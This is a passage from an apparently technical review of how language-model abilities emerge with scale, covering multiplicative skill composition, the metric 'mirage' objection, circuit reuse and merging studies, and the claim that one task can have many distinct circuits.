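In the quantization model, each circuit helps as soon as a network learns it. Suppose instead that a behaviour needs k circuits at once, and that each works on a given input with probability p, independently of the others. The behaviour then succeeds with probability p^k. With five circuits, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the success rate from 0.001% to 3%, while an equal increase from 0.5 to 0.9 raises it to 59%. Someone who measured only the behaviour would see almost nothing for a long time and then a steep rise.

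Multiplying the parts' success rates assumes that the parts fail independently. If all five fail on the same hard inputs, the behaviour works as often as each part does and improves no more suddenly than they do. If their failures never overlap, the behaviour works less often than p^k. At p = 0.9, each part fails on a different tenth of the inputs, so the behaviour works on only 50% of them. Parts may also interfere with each other, or the network may learn a shortcut that avoids some of them.

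### A late colour in an image generator

The experimental case for this view began with Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on pictures of a single shape, either a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training set covered four of the eight combinations, and they then asked the models to generate the other four. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differed from every training image in at least two properties.

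By the fourth pass through the data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it drew mostly in red until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it could draw blue shapes in combinations that differed by one property from those in the training set. The small blue triangle appeared suddenly around the fortieth pass.

Okawa and colleagues calculated accuracy by multiplying the probabilities from three classifiers, which judged each image's shape, colour and size. Adding the probabilities instead made progress look smooth, so the multiplicative pattern is partly a result of how they defined accuracy. The separate curves are better evidence, because they show that colour came last and delayed the rise in overall accuracy. But one late part is enough to explain that delay, without several gradually improving parts multiplying together.

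Okawa and colleagues also tried photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties. The model again tended to learn combinations later if they were further from the training set, though it learned one unseen combination before some that were in the training data.

They add a toy model of the timing. At each training step, a network has a fixed chance q of learning each of n abilities, and it never forgets one. The chance that it has all n by step t is

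P = (1 − (1 − q)^t)^n.

With q = 1%, the chance of having a single ability rises from 10% to 90% between steps 11 and 230. For 100 abilities together, the same rise happens between steps 377 and 683. So needing more abilities delays the rise without shortening it. The rise looks sudden because it follows a long flat stretch, especially on the logarithmic axes researchers usually use for scale. On those axes, it covers a 21-fold range of steps for one ability and less than a twofold range for 100. Reaching 90% takes only about three times as many steps for 100 abilities as for one, because every ability in the model is equally easy to learn.

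### Additive and joint versions of the same behaviour

In the quantization model, some quanta are much rarer than others, and a joint behaviour appears only once the network has learned the rarest quantum it needs. For example, suppose a network chooses between two answers that start with equal logits, using the quanta ranked 10, 100 and 1,000. In the additive version, each quantum adds 2 to the right answer's lead in logits as soon as the network learns it. In the joint version, the lead is 6 if the network has learned all three quanta and 0 otherwise.

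| Quanta learned so far | Additive: lead | Additive: probability of right answer | Joint: lead | Joint: probability of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 88% | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% | 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 6 | 99.8% |

The additive version improves at three scales, but the joint version improves only at the last. That scale takes 100 times as many parameters as the first and, with the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured, about 150 times as much data. The first two quanta don't improve the joint behaviour until the network learns the third, so it must have learned them because they help to predict other text.

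Loss can follow a smooth scaling law even when behaviours need several circuits at once. Suppose every token needs five quanta, drawn independently in proportion to how often each is used, and the quanta a network still lacks account for a share S of all uses. The network then fails on a share 1 − (1 − S)^5 of tokens, which is close to 5S when S is small. If S falls as a power law, so does 5S, with the same exponent. We therefore can't tell from the average loss whether the underlying behaviours depend on their circuits additively or jointly.

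### Learning the connection

A network that has all the parts may still lack a connection between them. In the "Nobel Peace" model, for example, the copying head is useless without the neuron that reads its output. Similarly, a model can have learned both facts that a two-hop question requires it to chain and still get the question wrong. If the connection is one more thing to learn, a behaviour with k parts needs k + 1 quanta. The connection could easily be the rarest of these, since a model can learn it only from text that uses the parts together.

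*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) models skills as points in a random graph, where any two are linked with the same probability. The average number of links per skill therefore grows with both that probability and the number of skills. Once the average passes one, a giant cluster forms in a graph that previously had only small, separate clusters. The theory assumes that a model can combine only skills inside the giant cluster. By the standard formula for random graphs, raising the average from 1.5 to 2 links expands this cluster from 58% to 80% of skills, and the chance that five random skills all belong to it rises from 7% to 32%. The ability to combine skills would then appear abruptly even if the model already had every skill. The theory's accuracy curves come from simulations with plausible parameter values, and it is not known whether skills in a real model are linked in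 this way.

### Arora and Goyal's theory of skill combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, derive a more gradual picture, in which models become competent at combinations of skills soon after the individual skills. They imagine a graph that links each short text to the skills needed to understand it. Each text comes with hypothetical multiple-choice questions that test understanding, such as who feared violence in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on the texts linked to that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on texts linked to both.

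The theory has three main assumptions:

1. The model's error on these questions closely tracks its reducible loss.
2. The reducible loss follows a scaling law, under which ten times the parameters and data roughly halves it.
3. Each text requires k skills, drawn at random and independently of each other.

A model with a low average error could still fail completely on some skills if its mistakes all involved those skills. Arora and Goyal use the third assumption to limit this. Because the links are random and texts vastly outnumber skills, no small set of texts can contain most of the links to many skills. If the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts and each text needs eight skills, their formula guarantees a success rate of at least 69% on at least 80% of skills.

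For pairs of skills, they join the texts two by two and count a mistake if the model fails on either half. This at most doubles the error rate, and each double text draws on 16 random skills, or eight random pairs. If a tenfold scale-up cuts mistakes from 10% of single texts to 5%, the model fails on at most 10% of double texts. The same calculation then guarantees at least 69% accuracy on at least 80% of pairs, while the guarantee for single skills rises to about 84%. Each tenfold scale-up therefore doubles the number of skills the model can combine as well as it once handled single skills, first to two and then to four.

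This is the product argument when p, the probability that each part works, is close to 1. Two parts that each work 95% of the time will both work about 90% of the time. Four parts that each work 97.5% of the time will also all work about 90% of the time, so halving each part's error rate roughly offsets doubling the number of parts. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Their results are lower bounds, so real models could improve faster.

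The argument depends on skills being drawn at random. If writers mostly used skills in familiar groups, unusual pairs would appear in so few texts that a model could fail on all of them with little effect on its average loss. With random draws, the training text covers combinations so evenly that competence on average implies competence on most of them. In Arora and Goyal's example, 10,000 skills form about 10^32 ordered groups of eight, and a model trained on 10^13 tokens could be competent on most of these groups after seeing only a tiny fraction of them.

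The theory also doesn't define what it means to combine skills. When two texts are joined, a pair of skills can include one from each text, and the model can succeed on that pair by using each skill separately. This is weaker than joint dependence, in which one circuit is useless without the other.

### The Skill-Mix test

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested combination more directly by asking chatbots to write a short text on a random topic using k skills picked at random from a list of 101. One request was for at most two sentences about sewing that illustrate modus ponens (a form of logical argument), a red herring and a metaphor. Every skill had a Wikipedia entry or listing, so the models had probably been trained on text about each one, but there are far too many combinations for training text to cover them all.

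GPT-4 graded the answers, with spot checks by Yu and colleagues, who found it more reliable than their other grader, Llama-2-70B. Its own results as a writer allow a rough check of the product argument:

| Skills requested (k) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of skills shown | 96% | 88% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| That share to the power k | 92% | 68% | 60% | 47% | 35% |
| Answers with full marks | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

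The product roughly matches the decline, but only if the per-skill share falls as k grows. If GPT-4 had kept its 96% share from two skills, the product for six would be 78%, but GPT-4 got full marks only 29% of the time. Each skill therefore became harder to show when there were more to fit in, which breaks the independence assumption. The limit of k − 1 sentences probably contributed.

Larger Llama-2 models did better on pairs of skills. The models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters got full marks on 5%, 22% and 28% of answers, respectively. On three skills, the figures were 0%, 5% and 2%. GPT-4's score for six skills fell to 8% in the harshest version of the test, which removed common skills and gave no credit for skills that the answer named.

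In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) then trained Llama-2-13B on texts written by GPT-4. An answer counts towards the scores below only if it got full marks on the whole list of skills.

| Training texts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 24% | 2% | 1% |
| One skill each | 88% | 27% | 5% | 0% |
| One, two or three skills each | 96% | 65% | 33% | 15% |

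Training on single skills nearly doubled the model's success rate on one skill, to 88%. If the skills were independent and did not need to be connected, that rate would give 77% on pairs and 68% on triples, but the model scored 27% and 5%. Training on combinations raised the pair and triple scores much further, and also helped with groups of four, which the training texts never included.

Zhao and colleagues used only literary and rhetorical skills in the combined texts, then tested the model on combinations of other skills, such as logic and common-sense reasoning. The rate of full marks for combining three of these skills rose from 4% to 37%, compared with 5% after training on single skills alone. They conclude that the model had learned a general skill of combining. The texts may also have taught it to fit several devices into very few sentences, and the scores don't distinguish between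 these explanations.

Newer models have a smaller version of the same problem. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. All of them lost between 4% and 10% accuracy on a skill when the task also needed other skills. This happened even with logic, where they were close to perfect on single-skill tasks. These small losses multiply, so if accuracy on each of three independent skills drops from 95% to 88%, success on all three drops from 86% to 68%.

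### The objection that the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use the product argument against the idea that abilities appear suddenly. Suppose that an answer has k tokens and a model gets each right with probability p. If p improves smoothly with scale, a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer will still show a jump, because it measures p^k. The logarithm of the same quantity is k·ln p, which is just the average loss per token multiplied by −k:

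| p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p^5 | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |
| ln(p^5) | −3.5 | −2.6 | −1.8 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Over these five values, the gains in p^5 grow from 5 to 26 percentage points, while the gains in its logarithm shrink from 0.9 to 0.6. If the loss per token follows a power law in model size, the log-probability of the whole answer does too.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on arithmetic in the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities claimed to appear suddenly did so under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice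 grading. The LaMDA models' jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities.

This is a strong objection to inferring joint circuits from a jump in accuracy. But it concerns products across the tokens of an answer, and circuits can also combine within a single prediction. In the joint example above, the loss on one token, a continuous measure, stays at 0.69 until the network learns the quantum ranked 1,000, then drops to 0.002. The logits can also rise late when the circuits strengthen gradually. If the right answer's lead in logits were 6s^5, where s is the strength of each of five circuits, it would be 0.2 at s = 0.5 and 3.5 at s = 0.9.

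Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities may really appear abruptly, and describe the idea that a task might need a combination of quanta as very interesting. All-or-nothing measures also matter when a partly correct answer is useless, such as a sum with one wrong digit. In those cases the ability does become useful suddenly, and the log-probability helps to forecast when.

Later studies looked for jumps in continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured accuracy, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. All three began to improve only once a model's training loss fell below a certain value. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, but steady growth in logits can still produce a late rise in probabilities, so log-probabilities would have been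 a stricter test. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, changed abruptly at the same point in small transformers. An overview from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

### Whether composite tasks come after their parts

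Joint dependence also predicts the order in which skills appear, because a network can't perform a composite task before it has the parts. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this during training on models from four open families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis holds that models acquire skills in a stable order that follows how the skills build on each other.

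They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", capitalising a letter or translating "hola" into "hello". Another 38 tasks chained such steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING" or "hola" into "olleh". They tested about 20 saved versions of each model, covering at most its first trillion training tokens, and dated a task's emergence to the first version that passed a fixed accuracy.

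In 54 of the 76 reported cases (71%), the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. If a composite task could emerge only once both its parts had, there would be no such exceptions. The 71% also includes ties, where the composite task and a part first appeared in the same saved version of the model, and there were probably many of these because so few versions were saved.

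All three cases in which the composite beat both parts involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole sentences, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites used single words. The part Liu and colleagues tested may therefore have been harder than the part the composite needed. They stress that they designed the dependencies themselves, and that these may not match the steps a model uses.

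The order of emergence was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs (1 would mean an identical order). Dating emergence instead to the point where a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score lowered the average to between 0.50 and 0.53. The stable order therefore depends partly on using the same score threshold for every model, and may reflect which tasks are hard in general as well as which build on others. The tests also required exact answers, so the objection about metrics applies to the timing.

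Liu and colleagues then tried to predict each composite task's learning curve from the model's internal representations. For every task, they averaged the model's internal state, or the output of a few attention heads, just before the model gave a correct answer. They predicted the curve of a held-out composite task from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to those with similar representations. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation over training, depending on the model. Because the method needs representations from correct answers, it can reconstruct how a model learned a task but can't forecast an ability the model doesn't yet have.

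When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks as the basis, the explained share fell slightly on average, from 75% to 69%, but the typical error in predicted accuracy more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.24. The simple tasks thus predicted the curve's shape nearly as well, but its height less accurately. The researchers take this as a sign of a bottleneck in composition, which would fit the idea that networks have to learn the connection separately. The product argument could also explain similar errors without a bottleneck. If two parts each work 70% of the time, a method that blends their curves predicts about 70% for the composite, but if the parts are independent, the composite would work only 49% of the time.

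## The view that circuits are reusable parts that can be combined

On the modular view, networks reuse a limited set of parts rather than having separate circuits for every task. If so, a larger model would not have to learn each new behaviour from scratch. For example, a model that can already detect repeated words and copy earlier words might need only a new connection between the two abilities to do a new task. A modest number of parts could therefore support a very large number of behaviours.

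This view bundles together three claims that need separate evidence:

- Networks use the same parts for different tasks.
- Researchers can merge circuits found for different tasks into one that works.
- Networks themselves combine parts they already have to do something new.

Only the claim about what networks do on their own bears directly on whether scale lets models compose abilities. When researchers merge two circuits, the network hasn't combined them itself. And a network may share parts between two tasks because it learned both in training, yet be unable to combine those parts for a task it wasn't trained on.

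### Two tasks that use mostly the same heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Each Colored Objects prompt contains one worked example, then a question such as what colour the pencil is when there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on the table. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours on the table, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. On IOI it always preferred the right name.

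They used path patching on both tasks and kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage. The circuit for Colored Objects works as follows.

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the word is a repeat.
2. At the end of the prompt, three "content gatherer" heads attend to the question and pick up which object it is about.
3. Mover heads attend to the three colours and copy the one that gets the most attention.

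Detecting the repeat determines which name the mover heads ignore in IOI and which colour they attend to here. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) belong to both. The other seven are three S-inhibition heads and a negative name mover, used only in IOI, and the three content gatherers, used only here.

To test whether any two tasks would overlap this much, Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for completing a date range ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17") and for naming a country's capital. Between 17% and 25% of the components in these circuits also appeared in the IOI or Colored Objects circuits. These figures understate the overlap because half or more of the components in the two extra circuits are MLP blocks, while the IOI and Colored Objects circuits contain only attention heads by design. Among attention heads alone, the Colored Objects circuit shares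 4 of the 9 in the date circuit and 4 of the 7 in the capitals circuit. The IOI and Colored Objects circuits still overlap much more, sharing 25 of the 28 heads in the smaller circuit (89%), but some of this overlap probably reflects heads that many tasks use.

An intervention by Merullo and colleagues provides stronger evidence. The inhibition heads are active on Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so give no useful signal. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover.

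The gain in accuracy means little by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide which colours to suppress. The effect on the mover heads, which are further along the circuit and which the researchers had left alone, is more informative. These heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This is the response we would expect from the IOI circuit, so the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads seems to work for colours as well as names.

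Larger models shared fewer heads between the tasks. For each task, Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in XL, four of the ten IOI heads also acted as mover heads on Colored Objects. A larger model may have several sets of heads that can do the same job, and use different sets for different tasks. That would fit what Tigges and colleagues found, which is that algorithms are more stable than the components that carry them out.

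### Overlap between unrelated tasks

Li and Subramani ask whether overlap is evidence of a shared algorithm, since some components may be necessary for everything a model does. They found circuits for six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI and science exam questions, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They then repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons instead of whole heads and blocks.

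| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between two tasks' circuits (shared parts divided by all parts in either) | 0.56 | near 0 |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

At the level of heads and blocks, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The figures come from EAP-IG, a gradient-based search method. A second method, RelP, also gave a smaller difference for heads and blocks (5.4 points) than for neurons (26.8 points). However, the circuits themselves depended on the method. The two methods' head-and-block circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

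Most of the components that circuits share are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical example's circuit contained between 20 and 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin any task, so the lack of specificity at this level is not very surprising. It is also weak evidence about more selective circuits, such as the GPT-2 Medium circuits, which contained no MLP blocks.

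A high percentage of shared components is therefore weak evidence of a common algorithm unless researchers also know how much unrelated tasks share. Li and Subramani make this criticism of several earlier studies, including one by Merullo and colleagues. It applies more to Merullo and colleagues' 78% figure than to the rest of their case, because they also worked out what each group of heads did and correctly predicted how the mover heads would respond to an intervention.

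Neurons pose a different problem for the modular view. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of the neurons recur from one example to the next. Heads and blocks recur reliably, but mostly because they serve every task. A reusable part should appear whenever its function is needed and not otherwise, and neither neurons nor heads and blocks quite fit that description. The neurons that do recur usually matter, although removing the recurring neurons for IOI left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani also tried features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's internal state into more interpretable pieces. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model they tested this way, features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

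All of these models are small, and a larger one might have room for circuits that are both stable across examples and distinct from those for other tasks.

### Merging circuits for string edits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied both sharing and merging in a network they trained for the purpose. It is a transformer with 58 million parameters, made up of an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They trained it on about 83,000 examples of ten string-edit operations and compositions of them. Six of the operations change a single string. Given ABCD, they return the following:

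- copy: ABCD
- echo: ABCDD
- repeat: ABCDABCD
- reverse: DCBA
- swap: DBCA
- shift: BCDA

The other four operations take two strings and either join them or drop one. The network was right at least 94% of the time on each single-string operation, and between 83% and nearly 100% of the time on the two-string operations.

To find a circuit, Mondorf and colleagues froze the network and gave each neuron in the outputs of its attention and MLP modules a mask value m between 0 and 1. The neuron's signal then becomes

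m·z + (1 − m)·z̄,

where z is its actual value and z̄ is its average over examples of the operation. A value of 1 keeps the neuron and 0 ablates it. They then adjusted the mask values to minimise

(mismatch with the full network's output) + λ·(sum of all mask values).

The second term favours small circuits, and λ sets how strongly. For copy, raising λ from 0.000001 to 0.001 shrank the circuit from 30% of the neurons to about 10% and lowered faithfulness from 0.999 to 0.833. Faithfulness here measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full network's. Each mask value comes from a smooth step function, which the researchers made steeper during the search so that every value ended up at 0 or 1. The method doesn't test completeness.

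All ten circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.90 on their own operation. Mondorf and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other operations to see whether the circuits shared functions. The echo, repeat and swap circuits could also copy, with the repeat circuit reaching 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not do the other operations. It was the smallest circuit, and the others largely contained it. This fits the idea that several operations share copying as a part.

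But overlap did not predict well what a circuit could do. Most pairs of circuits had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet did worse than other circuits on operations other than their own. Averaging over whole outputs can also overstate what a circuit does. The copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on swap because swap leaves most of the string unchanged, but only 0.01 on the tokens that copy and swap treat differently.

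Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron in either circuit. The table gives the accuracy of each circuit alone and of each merged circuit.

| Circuits merged | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat and reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| swap and repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| swap and repeat | shift | 7% | 1% | 31% |
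| repeat and reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| swap and reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| reverse and echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |
| swap and repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

The first three rows support composition, since each union does something that neither circuit could do well alone. The most striking example is echo, which rises from almost nothing to 78%. The last three rows show the harm that merging can do. The repeat circuit lost its ability to repeat when it was merged with the swap circuit, although all its neurons were still there. If circuits were self-contained parts, adding neurons around them would not have this effect.

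It is also unclear whether the union builds echo out of repeating and reversing. The full network performs echo 99.9% of the time, and the union restores more of that network than either circuit does, so it may have recovered enough of the network's existing echo circuit to work. Adding an equal number of randomly chosen neurons to the repeat circuit would help to separate these explanations. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the union shifts the repeat circuit's activity towards that of the reverse circuit, and into a form that lets the network perform echo.

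The results also depend on the values used for ablation. Neurons outside a union are fixed at their averages for the first circuit's operation, so the order of the circuits can affect the result. Those averages may also carry information about which operation to perform, which might be why the copy circuit keeps copying when the input specifies a swap. When Mondorf and colleagues used zeros instead, they found substantially different circuits for the single-string operations, and which circuits could perform which operations also changed.

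### Merged circuits as a guide to fine-tuning

Researchers can also compare a merged circuit with the circuit a network uses for a composite task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with two-step calculations such as (61 − 45) × 45. They found one circuit for addition and subtraction, another for multiplication and division, and a third for the two-step calculations. They then merged the two single-step circuits and counted how many of the highest-scoring edges the merged circuit shared with the two-step circuit.

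| Circuits compared | Shared among top 100 edges | Shared among top 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Merged and two-step | 69 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 286 |

The two-step circuit seems to use edges that the model also uses for single steps. But the comparison doesn't show how much merging helped, which would require knowing the overlap between the two-step circuit and each single-step circuit alone. The lower rows also indicate that different arithmetic tasks already share about half of their top 100 edges.

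Wang, Hu and colleagues next used the circuits to guide fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a model's layers and leaves its original weights unchanged. They gave extra capacity to the five layers whose circuit edges changed most during fine-tuning. The model solved 0.9% of the two-step sums before fine-tuning. Afterwards it solved 67.2% when the layers were chosen using the two-step circuit, 65.5% when they were chosen using the merged circuit, and 62.3% when they were chosen at random. Ordinary LoRA reached 64.7% with more than twice as many trainable parameters.

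The merged circuit was therefore a fairly good guide to where training would help, though its advantage over random layers was only about 3 points. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that combining circuits "can effectively represent the circuits of the compositional task". Their result is narrower, because the merged circuit only helped to choose which layers to train, and the model learned to do the sums by training on two-step examples.

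### Thirty-nine circuits in a speech model

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) merged dozens of circuits rather than just two. They found 39 circuits in HuBERT, a model that turns recorded speech into internal representations. Each circuit detects whether a syllable contains a particular English vowel or consonant. The recordings were of syllables with one consonant and one vowel, in either order.

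They mistakenly describe the experiments of Mondorf and colleagues as limited to toy models generated with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into transformer weights. Mondorf and colleagues used the Tracr models only to check that the mask-learning method could recover known circuits. The unions described above came from the trained network with 58 million parameters.

Simple unions also worked badly in HuBERT, and Wei and colleagues give two reasons. The first, which they call density domination, is that some circuits keep 2–3% of the model's weights and others 15–20%, so the union of a sparse circuit and a dense one behaves like the dense one. The second is interference, in which a weight or edge that one circuit needs harms another.

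To deal with density, they rescale each circuit's contribution to every weight matrix. If d_i is the share of the matrix that circuit i keeps, and there are N circuits, the scale factor is

σ_i = (d_1·d_2·…·d_N)^(1/N) / d_i,

within fixed limits. For two circuits that keep 2% and 18% of a matrix, the numerator is 6%, so the sparse circuit's factor is 3 and the dense one's is one third.

To handle interference, they use a greedy search that tries merging the circuits' masks one matrix at a time, treating the edges into each component as a matrix too. If any detector's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, falls more than 0.02 below its unmerged level, the circuits keep separate versions of that matrix.

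The order of merging also matters. Adding vowels one at a time to a growing cluster gave 77.9% accuracy at telling 15 vowels apart, compared with 82.3% with no merging. Merging vowels into pairs, then pairs into fours and so on, gave 81.8% and needed fewer tests. The tree in the name CircuitTree records what each group shares. If two vowels can share a matrix but a third cannot, the first two still share it.

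Wei and colleagues built one tree for vowels and one for consonants, and used them to transcribe whole syllables. The merged system was right 64.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% when all 39 circuits stayed separate. At least some circuits shared 99.5% of the matrices, and all circuits within a tree shared 30.3%.

This is good evidence that researchers can merge many circuits with little loss, but much weaker evidence that merging creates a new ability. A separate circuit decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and a fixed template puts the two detected sounds in that order. The unmerged system uses the same arrangement and does slightly better, so the ordering circuit and the template combine the sounds, and merging only lets the detectors share weights.

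### Combining parts inside the network

The shared heads in GPT-2 Medium and the copy circuit inside other string-edit circuits support the claim that networks reuse parts. The string-edit unions and CircuitTree support the claim that researchers can merge these parts, though the losses depend heavily on the method. The overlap in two-step arithmetic suggests that networks may also combine parts themselves, but that model had to be trained on the combination.

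The string-edit network combines operations. It scored 87.8% on the standard test set, which includes nested operations such as reversing a string and then repeating it. But its training data also included nested operations, and unions of circuits for separate operations don't show how the network nests them.

GPT-2 Medium's failures on Colored Objects are a counterexample. The model has heads that identify the object in question (content gatherers) and heads that can suppress wrong answers (inhibition heads), but it doesn't use them together. The suppression works when researchers direct it at the right words. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about which object matters may not be ready when the inhibition heads run, because the content gatherers are mainly in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. If so, a deeper model might succeed because it has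 similar heads in later layers, and a model that used its layers twice might succeed on the second pass.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a network combining steps. The researchers traced neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as it named the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing the activity of these neurons changed the answer. The model combined the steps without a researcher joining them together. However, this is a single familiar kind of question, so it remains unclear how widely models can do this, and whether they can do it with facts that never appeared together in training.

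## The view that a behaviour has no unique set of circuits

The three views so far assume that each behaviour depends on a definite set of circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that no such set exists. In their view, most circuit research assumes a "functional anisotropy hypothesis", that each function has a unique or nearly unique location in the network. They see this assumption in the field's benchmarks. Some score a search method by how closely it recovers a known circuit built with Tracr. Others reward the smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour, which assumes that shrinking a circuit leads to a single core.

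Chen, Jin and colleagues hold that one task can have many circuits that share few edges, and that each circuit is enough to perform the task. They also hold that these circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only when other heads fail.

### Searching again with a penalty for reuse

The method builds on *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), which found that published circuits often did little better than chance when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. Researchers now call a circuit that passes this stricter test a sheaf. To find sheaves, Yu, Niu and colleagues built DiscoGP, a search method that leaves the network's weights unchanged.

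1. Each of the roughly 32,500 edges in GPT-2 small gets an adjustable score l. A sigmoid function σ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, which acts as the edge's chance of staying in the circuit.
2. The search samples a mask that switches every edge fully on or off, and runs the network with the switched-off edges sending zero.
3. It then adjusts the scores to reduce three penalties. As in Mondorf and colleagues' mask search, the first two keep the circuit small and close to the full model's answers. The third grows when the complement (the network without the circuit) favours one answer over the others.

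Chen, Jin and colleagues add a fourth penalty. Once a search has found a sheaf R, the next search also tries to reduce

(λ/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R,

where |E| is the number of edges in the network and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every edge that the new sheaf shares with R now has a cost, so repeated searches tend to move apart.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced one sheaf with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, compared with 18.5% for two sheaves from searches without the penalty. The 4.1% overlap is about twice that expected from two random sets of these sizes, which would share about 46 edges (1.9%), though Chen, Jin and colleagues describe such overlaps as close to chance. The sheaves differ more in their connections than in their components.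 Each uses about 70% of the components, and 64% of the components found in at least one sheaf are in both.

They then ran 20 searches for each task. The grammar row below covers six kinds of agreement. The reflexives row covers one of these, in which the model must continue "Margaret is describing" with "herself" and not "himself". In the docstring task, the model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

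| Task | Accuracy of two sheaves | Their overlap | Average edges over 20 searches | Edges in all 20 sheaves | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |
| Grammar | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 759 | 37 | 5,289 |
| Reflexives | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 765 | 15 | 5,791 |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 1,000 | 18 | 7,314 |

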